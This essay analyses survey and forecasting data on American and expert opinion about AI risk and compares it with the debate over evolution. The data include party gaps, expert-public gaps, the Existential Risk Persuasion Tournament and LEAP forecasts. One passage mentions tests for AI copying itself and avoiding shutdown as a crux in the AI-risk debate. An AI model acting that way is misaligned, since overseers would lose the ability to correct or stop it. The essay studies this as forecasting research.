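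The public can divide differently over an AI concern that is already political. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reports that 45 percent of college graduates were concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 25 percent of people without a high school degree. It also reports a 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. People who answer this question probably draw on their existing views on energy and the climate.

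The most striking feature of opinion on evolution was that the parties were further apart among graduates than among other people. None of these figures can show whether the same is true of AI, because none breaks answers down by party and education together. But in Wisconsin's results from October 2025, there was almost no party gap for education to widen.

### Religion and trust in science

Religion divided Americans over evolution more than anything else, but pollsters have hardly examined whether it divides them over AI. They routinely report answers by party, age and sex, but seldom by church attendance or denomination. Party is a poor substitute for religion, because churchgoing was linked to views on evolution independently of party.

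Religious belief could make people either less or more worried about AI. Some believers may share the intelligent-design writers' doubts that machines can think, while others may worry more because they think humans should not create minds. Such objections are fairly common. In the Wisconsin survey, 29 percent agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, 46 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. In the same survey, 59 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Secular people can hold these views too, so only a breakdown by religion could show whether believers are more likely to hold them.

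The Wisconsin researchers sorted people by their attitude to science, using a measure that combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and belief that science benefits society. People with low scores were slightly more likely to see AI as a high risk (53 percent) than people with high scores (48 percent), and those in the middle were the least likely (44 percent). The difference was much wider on AI's benefits, which 37 percent of people with high scores and 18 percent of those with low scores rated as high.

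People who trust scientists are more likely to accept what scientists say about evolution. People who trust science also tend to be more hopeful about AI, but they are not much more or less likely to fear it. The weak link with fear is understandable, because AI experts haven't given the public one clear message about the danger for trusting people to adopt. AI is also a product of science, so the suspicion of scientists that leads people to reject evolution may lead them to accept that AI is dangerous.

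Eom and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans saw similar risks in AI but differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot.

### Are the parties moving apart?

Polling in 2023 showed no sign of a party divide over existential risk. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey, says 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The September 2026 results look very different. YouGov's newest party figures come from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The table lists polls in order of fieldwork, with answers in percent. A positive gap means Democrats were more worried.

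| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| Wisconsin, October 2025 | AI is a high risk for society | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56 | 49 | 7 |
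| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |

Because the questions differ, we can't calculate an exact rate of change from the table. Many of the Republicans who didn't choose "very serious" may still think the risks are fairly serious. But the AP-NORC question is close to the one YouGov asked in early May. If the two are comparable, the Republican share fell from 68 percent to about half over the summer while the Democratic share hardly changed, so the gap opened mainly because Republicans became less worried. Two pollsters with different methods found gaps of about the same size within ten days, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

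One possible cause is that politicians have started to take sides. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of major AI companies have called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, while President Trump has resisted one because China might gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competing with China and growing the economy as highly important, while Democrats were more likely to give that rating to limiting environmental harm. A Republican who thinks AI is dangerous could still answer that the pace is fine because slowing down seems worse. This doesn't explain the answers to YouGov's question as well, because that question was about the risks themselves.

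In earlier Pew surveys, answers seemed to depend on which party was in power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. The parties were equally distrustful of AI companies in 2024, but a gap had opened by 2026, when 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly.

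Democrats and Republicans still agree on much of AI policy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Most people in both parties also told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favour independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slow development, and only 9 percent oppose them. Because so few people oppose such standards, most Republicans almost certainly support them.

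Democrats and Republicans may agree less about regulating AI when a proposal is detailed. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 about a federal agency for AI similar to the one that approves drugs, Democrats were more in favour than Republicans. It found no difference by political identity on a pause in research, and suggested that people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, without the government. This fits Baum's expectation that conservatives will resist warnings about AI when they lead to regulation.

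The gaps from September 2026 meet the 10-point threshold for a party division and run in the same direction as the gap over evolution. At least among ordinary voters, they also contradict Bregman's view that the doubters are now on the left. But they concern AI's pace and general risks, and may not extend to extinction. In Rethink Priorities' poll, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats (6 to 3 percent) to name AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, partly because many more Democrats named climate change.

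The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported in March that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Such spending could divide candidates within each party as easily as it divides the parties from each other. Data centres, the large computing sites that AI depends on, could do the same. They had become an issue in several major races by October. Most Americans (65 percent) opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

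Neither party has yet won broad public trust on AI. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trust neither party on the issue, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do", and that either party could benefit by convincing people that it has the right approach.

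## Who is more worried when experts and the public answer the same question?

On most questions both groups answered, the public is more worried about AI than experts are, often by 20 to 40 percentage points. The pattern is reversed for evolution, because scientists assert a claim that much of the public doubts. The main exception for AI is a forecast in which experts put the chance of AI causing a deadly or very costly event by 2050 at nearly twice the public's figure.

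Three research teams have compared experts' and the public's answers to the same questions. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts from August to October that year. The LEAP panel asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The ninth wave followed in May and June. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked AI researchers some questions that the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, had asked the British public in 2023.

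The table gives answers in percent. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned. The last row gives each group's median probability estimate, and the other rows give shares of people.

| Survey | Answer | Experts | Public | Gap in points | More pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 | 39 | Public |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 | 36 | Public |
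| Pew | Highly concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 | 31 | Public |
| Pew | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 | 25 | Public |
| Pew | Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 | 20 | Public |
| Pew | Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 | 0 | Neither |
| Pew | Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 | 4 | Experts, slightly |
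| Pew | Government will regulate AI too little, rather than too much | 56 | about 60 | about 4 | Public, slightly |
| UCL and ONS | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9 | 28 | 19 | Public |
| LEAP, wave 8 | AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5 | 42 | 15.5 | Public |
| LEAP, wave 8 | AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4 | 66.7 | 1.7 | Neither |
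| LEAP, wave 9 | Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62 | 35 | 27 | Experts |

The widest gaps between experts and the public come from questions that weigh AI's benefits against its harms. In Pew's survey, 38 percent of each group felt equally concerned and excited, but 47 percent of experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11 percent of the public. A person who is very concerned but even more excited counts as "more excited". When Pew asked about one harm at a time, experts were about as worried as the public about bias and false information, and less worried about jobs and human contact.

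For AI to match evolution on this point, experts would have to affirm the danger by at least 15 points more than the public. Only the last row shows a gap that large, and even there the public's median answer was 35 percent, which is far from denying the danger.

### Whom Pew counts as an AI expert

Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024, then looked for the email addresses of those who lived in the United States. Respondents had to confirm that they lived there and that their work or research related to AI. Some conferences covered technical research, and others covered business, policy, social science, identity or ethics. The group is therefore broader than AI Impacts' sample of people who had published machine-learning papers.

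Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because no reliable figures exist on the makeup of the whole field. It warns that the results represent only the experts who responded.

This limitation hardly affects the largest gaps. LEAP found its experts in other ways, through citation counts, AI companies, economics conferences and policy institutes, and almost the same share expected a positive effect on the country (57.5 percent, compared with Pew's 56). The limitation matters more for the 4-point gap on inaccurate information, where experts from another set of conferences might have been slightly less worried than the public instead of slightly more.

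### Why LEAP's public is more hopeful than Pew's

The two surveys' results differ much more for the public. In LEAP, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17 percent in Pew's survey. Pew found 16 percent on a similar question about society in February 2026, so opinion didn't improve enough after 2024 to explain the gap. The different samples are a more likely cause.

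According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025), Pew recruits its standing panel by writing to random home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection and people can't volunteer. Of the panel members it picked for this survey, 91 percent answered. The response rate falls to 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, so the sample isn't perfect.

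Most of the people in LEAP's public sample volunteered. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects. It had found them on CloudResearch Connect, a website where people take part in studies for pay. It later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with only a high school education. Members earn $8 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy. The median member spends 29 minutes on each survey, while Pew aims for surveys that take 10 to 15 minutes.

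The institute weights these answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. But people who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with new technology than other people of the same age and party, and weighting can't correct for that.

*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* also offers indirect support. It compared answers to the same questions about AI from 1,099 adults recruited by Ipsos and 1,510 recruited on Prolific, a website similar to CloudResearch Connect. The two groups differed significantly on some questions, even though the Prolific sample had quotas for age, sex, race and politics.

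Pew's 39-point gap is therefore a better estimate of how far apart experts and ordinary Americans are in their hopes for AI than LEAP's 15.5-point gap. LEAP's public sample better shows what people predict when they have background information, half an hour and a reason to be accurate. It's unclear how a more typical public would have answered the question about a harmful event. More pessimism about AI might have raised its estimate above 35 percent, while less interest in AI might have lowered it.

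### AI researchers and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, and on benefits they did. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the British public. Among researchers, 87 percent thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57 percent of the public.

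The two groups were much closer on harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

A shared ranking doesn't prove that experts and the public are equally worried. Two people can agree that fraud is the worst thing about online banking even if one banks online every day and the other refuses to. But the ranking is evidence against the idea that the public, unlike researchers, fears imaginary dangers.

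The comparison is rough, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge, because they surveyed researchers in 92 countries and the ONS surveyed the public in only one. They checked the UK-based researchers separately and found no substantial differences on the major issues. The surveys were also about a year apart, and public opinion may have changed in that time. Neither problem could plausibly produce a gap as wide as the one between 1 percent and 36 percent.

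### How experts can be more hopeful and still expect a disaster

LEAP's experts were more likely than its public respondents to expect AI to have a good overall effect, but they also gave a higher chance of a serious AI-driven event. These answers are compatible. Most people think air travel does more good than harm, even though a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people.

Both answers make sense if experts expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. Suppose two people agree that, by 2050, very powerful AI would have a 70 percent chance of being good overall and a 75 percent chance of causing at least one event with 50 deaths. They also agree that weaker AI would do neither. The first person thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of becoming that powerful, and the second thinks the chance is 40 percent.

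- The first person's chance of a good overall effect is 56 percent (80 percent of 70), and of a deadly event 60 percent (80 percent of 75).
- The second person's chances are 28 and 30 percent.

They disagree only about how powerful AI will become, yet the first is both more hopeful and more inclined to expect a disaster.

LEAP has measured the expected size of AI's effects separately from whether they are good or bad. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

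In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts expected AI to reach an average level of 8.06 by 2040, compared with 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. These averages cover people who had also answered nine months earlier. Over that time, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07, widening the gap between them.

The public also expects slower progress. Experts saw a 50 percent chance that by 2030 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, succeeding four times out of five. The public's median year for this was 2037. Murphy and colleagues report that in an earlier wave, experts predicted AI would assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10 percent.

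If experts simply expect more from AI than the public does, they should also predict larger benefits from rapid progress, and they do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July 2026. The median expert predicted that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would together kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, but 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The public also predicted fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference was smaller.

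A separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists had similar results. In the findings summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers placed 40.9 percent of the scientists and 21.2 percent of the public in a group that sees both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 percent of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4 percent of the public.

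This explanation doesn't work for jobs. In Pew's survey, 64 percent of the public predicted fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of experts, even though the public had a lower opinion of what AI can do. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), 51 percent of experts thought that today's AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, compared with 19 percent of the public. No more than 26 percent of the public thought AI would do better than professionals at any task on Pew's list.

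Many people may expect employers to replace workers with AI even where it does the job worse. Experts may expect AI to create new jobs as it removes old ones. Most experts still expect AI to replace some workers; 62 percent expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

### How far to trust the 62 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the harmful event would come by 2035, assuming it happens by 2050. For experts, that implies a chance of about 31 percent by 2035, half of their 62 percent chance by 2050. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

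Some of the gap with the public may arise because people with little practice in forecasting think of the chance in a typical year and don't account for the number of years. An annual chance of 4 percent adds up to about 63 percent over the 24 and a half years to the end of 2050, and an annual chance of less than 2 percent adds up to 35 percent.

Carelessness is a less likely cause. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected faster AI progress than the other. The comparison covered only the panel's first three waves, which came before the question about the harmful event.

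The expert sample may also include too many people who work on AI safety. Twenty-eight percent of LEAP's expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat, compared with 14 percent of the people invited. The institute counted anyone who works on AI safety or catastrophic risk as having such ties. Giving these respondents less weight did not meaningfully change the results of the first three waves, but few questions in those waves were about disasters, on which this group probably differs most from other experts.

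The superforecasters' answers are better evidence that the 62 percent doesn't just reflect who joined the panel. Most of them qualified by accurately forecasting world politics, and their median was higher, at 70 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts made in 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025. On 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and both did better than educated members of the public. This is some reason to prefer their estimates to the public's 35 percent, but accuracy over three years doesn't guarantee accuracy over 25.

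The same gap may not exist for larger disasters. LEAP's ninth wave also included a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians. The public's medians could easily be higher, because even a small round answer such as 5 percent exceeds most of the experts' figures.

### Sex, self-interest, familiarity and distrust

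Several other differences between the groups might explain why experts are more hopeful. For example, most AI experts are men, and in both groups men are more positive about AI than women are. The table gives Pew's results in percent.

| Answer | Expert men | Expert women | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | 63 | 36 | 22 | 12 |
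| More excited than concerned | 53 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| More concerned than excited | 11 | 24 | 46 | 55 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 81 | 64 | 31 | 18 |

These figures imply that men made up a little over 70 percent of the experts. If the experts had been half men and half women, about 50 percent would have expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, instead of 56 percent. The 39-point gap with the public would have shrunk by 6 or 7 points. The 36-point gap in the share who were "more concerned than excited" would have shrunk by only 2 or 3 points.

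The ratio of men to women therefore accounts for a small part of the gap between experts and the public. Expert women were more hopeful than men in the public on every question in the table.

Self-interest could explain much more of the gap between experts and the public. Three-quarters of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public, and people whose careers depend on a technology have a motive to think well of it. Experts' trust in companies also varies with where they work. Among experts at private companies, 39 percent had little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60 percent of those at universities and 59 percent of the public.

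But an expert who thinks AI will be good for the country will expect a share of the benefits, so optimism may lead to personal expectations instead of resulting from them. LEAP's superforecasters, who mostly have no career in AI to protect, were the most hopeful group, with 69.8 percent expecting a positive effect. They may still expect to gain more from AI than most people do. Self-interest is an even worse explanation for the answers about the harmful event, because experts with a stake in AI have a reason to play down its dangers, yet they rated them higher than the public did.

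Familiarity may also help explain why the public is more worried, since experts know AI well and people may fear what they don't understand. The public is less sure of its views. When Pew asked people whether AI would help or harm them personally, 33 percent of adults and 9 percent of experts said they were unsure.

Knowing more about AI, though, seems to have less effect on how much people worry than on which harms they worry about. Experts were as worried as the public about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information, two faults that people who work with AI see often. Public concern also stayed level while chatbot use spread, and the newcomers at the Harvard event became more worried as they learned about AI risk.

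Distrust of institutions can explain only a little of the gap, because experts are nearly as distrustful as everyone else. Pew found that 53 percent of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62 percent of the public. For companies, the figures were 55 and 59 percent. Even if everyone who trusts the government were hopeful about AI and everyone who distrusts it were not, the 9-point difference in distrust would produce only a 9-point difference in hope, less than a quarter of the 39-point gap. The same calculation for companies gives 4 points.

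People's trust in institutions may matter more for what they want done about AI, and experts and the public agree on this subject. Both groups worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 57 percent of experts and 55 percent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

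## What changes when the question is about the future?

Nearly all scientists accept evolution because it left a great deal of evidence. The most disputed claims about AI concern events that have not happened, so experts have much less evidence and more room to disagree. People outside the field therefore have less reason to defer to any one group of AI experts than to biologists. A forecast can still be trustworthy if it follows from a well-tested theory or comes from people who have often been right about similar things.

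### Why claims about the past can become near-certain

The philosopher of science Carol Cleland argued in a 2002 paper that past events are easier to establish than future ones because a single event usually leaves many separate traces, and a few of them are enough to show that it happened. One of her examples is the asteroid that struck Earth about 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. Most traces of the impact have vanished, but geologists found enough to establish it. They found a thin layer of rock rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in Earth's crust but common in asteroids, and quartz grains with a kind of damage that only an enormous shock produces.

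By contrast, to predict the impact, a forecaster would have needed to know the asteroid's exact path and everything that could alter it, and missing one fact could have made the prediction wrong.

The traces of evolution are also independent of each other. Great apes have 24 pairs of chromosomes and humans have 23, so if they share an ancestor, two chromosomes probably joined in the human line. Geneticists found that human chromosome 2 matches two ape chromosomes laid end to end. Its middle contains remnants of the caps that chromosomes normally have only at their ends. Fossils of early humans also support a shared ancestor, and a mistake in dating a fossil couldn't produce a matching mistake in DNA.

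Evolution and AI risk differ in the evidence available, not only in whether the question is about the past or the future. Scientists still disagree about how life began because few traces survive from that time. Astronomers have a well-tested theory of how the Earth and Moon move, so they agree on the dates of eclipses centuries from now. Insurers can forecast next year's house fires quite well from the thousands in earlier years. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be a new kind of event, with no traces to study, no record of similar cases to count, and no well-tested theory that predicts it.

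### When agreement among experts is good evidence

Agreement is good evidence for a claim if the best explanation for the agreement is that the claim is true. But experts may agree because they copied each other, because they have the same interests, or because people who disagree don't join the field. In a 2013 paper, Boaz Miller, another philosopher of science, proposed ways to rule out such explanations. He proposed that the evidence should come from several different methods, and that the people who agree should have varied backgrounds and employers but share standards for what counts as evidence.

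In a 2001 paper on how a layperson can choose between rival experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman recommended checking their track records. He also warned against relying only on how many experts hold each view. If a thousand followers believe whatever their guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

The consensus on evolution passes all of these tests. Biologists have a motive to judge for themselves, since anyone who disproved common ancestry would become famous. The evidence comes from rocks, genes, anatomy and the geography of species. The people who agree include chemists, engineers and believers who think God guided the process. Scientists have also used evolutionary theory to predict correctly what they would find. Palaeontologists looking for a fossil of an animal between fish and four-legged land animals searched in Arctic Canada because the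 rocks there were the right age, and in 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with wrist-like bones in its fins.

AI experts have no consensus on existential risk to test in this way, but some smaller groups largely agree among themselves. Safety researchers, for example, mostly think the danger is serious. Their agreement does less well on Miller's and Goldman's tests:

- **Independence:** many of them belong to the same movement or were worried before they entered the field, so their opinions are partly one opinion repeated.
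- **Varied evidence:** there are laboratory experiments, real incidents and theoretical arguments, but the step from any of these to human extinction relies mainly on the arguments.
- **Diversity:** concern falls sharply outside the group, among other academics and people in industry.
- **Record of success:** nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so the closest substitute is a record of predicting AI progress.

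An outsider therefore has to look at safety researchers' reasons and can't rely on how many of them agree, though none of this shows that the researchers are wrong.

### What the 2022 forecasting tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with a good record on near-term questions have a particular view of the long-term danger. Of the 169 participants, some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters. They gave probabilities, explained them, and could earn money by persuading each other.

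According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. These subjects share little technical knowledge, so part of the disagreement about AI probably comes from a general view of how fragile the world is. The specialists were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement (about 42 percent, compared with 9 percent).

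*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Some participants blamed the format. One doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics, and another, who lost motivation, said replies often took more than a week. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

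By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability, in percent, that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 | 21.4 |
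| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The specialists forecast all four outcomes better than the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were unrelated, the specialists' forecasts would have made this set of results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But the outcomes are closely related, because the same advances in language models produced all of them. If they always rose and fell together, the whole table would be hardly any stronger evidence than its most surprising row, where the ratio is a little under 4. The evidence favours the specialists by a ratio somewhere between these two.

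The specialists lost this advantage on other subjects, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and specialists were further off. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. In these examples the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on green technology and less accurate on AI.

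Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, also beat the typical individual forecaster. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no disaster is right until one happens, so success on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster could predict a disaster.

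Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term danger, so Goldman's advice to trust the experts with the better record doesn't favour either side so far. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and specialists gave it 9 percent.

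### Eight weeks of argument between the worried and the unworried

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up project in April and May 2023 that offered better conditions for debate. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The team recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all of them specialists, and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

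During the project, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent among worried participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so these figures don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

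Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The groups also agreed on some large questions. The worried group gave an 88 percent chance, and the sceptics 90 percent, that AI will outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically important fields by 2100.

They disagreed mainly about what happens afterwards, and how fast. Asked when AI will replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median worried participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics a 30 percent chance, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The sceptics therefore thought severe harm was quite possible, but expected it much later, if at all. Many of them also found their own estimates for this century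 worryingly high.

The two groups started from different comparisons. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity seemed very unlikely. The worried group observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both observations are true, but they lead to different forecasts. When there are many similar cases, a forecaster can count them. When there aren't, the answer depends on which past events people consider similar, and discussion can't force them to agree on that.

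The groups also differed in what they accepted as evidence, so they failed Miller's test of shared standards. The worried participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics generally doubted that such arguments help predict the future, but said they would change their estimates after real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

One reader who commented on the results agreed with the sceptics, reasoning that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record is probably too weak to outweigh the fact that long, complicated predictions usually fail. This is a serious point, since the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 1 or 2 percent. But they had earned their record mostly on short-term questions about world politics, and they underestimated change in AI more than the specialists did.

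### Why near-term evidence didn't settle it

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, and a no would reassure the worried group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

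Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 out of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair of opponents. The two sides mostly expected similar things by 2030, so events by then can't do much to show which side is right about 2100. The worried group was also unsure how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics were unsure whether AI would seek power and whether new lethal technologies would appear, so progress that reassures one group may not reassure the other.

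Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from colleagues can be sensible, but it also makes the opinions within each group less independent than their number suggests.

### A forecast that came due early

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. For example, the LEAP panel's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous problems in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when the experts answered, between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

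The table also gives the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. All figures are in percent.

| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts (at most) | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts (at least) | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
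| 2030 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 2040 | 30 | 60 | 81 | 80 |

Experts with low forecasts often wrote that these problems need deep new ideas, which they thought the current kind of AI could not produce. One mathematician on the panel said that AI's new results "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". Experts with high forecasts pointed to rapid progress on mathematical tests and to a hint from the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers as experts.

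AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI assigned about 10,000 AI agents to it on 28 August 2026, and within 88 hours they had proved that the equations sometimes break down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance".

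So an event that the median expert had given a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027 happened more than a year before that date. Other forecasters were surprised too. In mid-2026, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, was December 2035. But only 17 people had answered, and the question was stricter because it required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

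The LEAP question may still officially resolve as "no" for 2027. A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. If people found it, a majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably could not have been made without AI. Mayland took this to mean that the institute must formally recognise the solution, which its rules allow no sooner than two years after publication. Even if a suitable journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, those two years would not end until September 2028.

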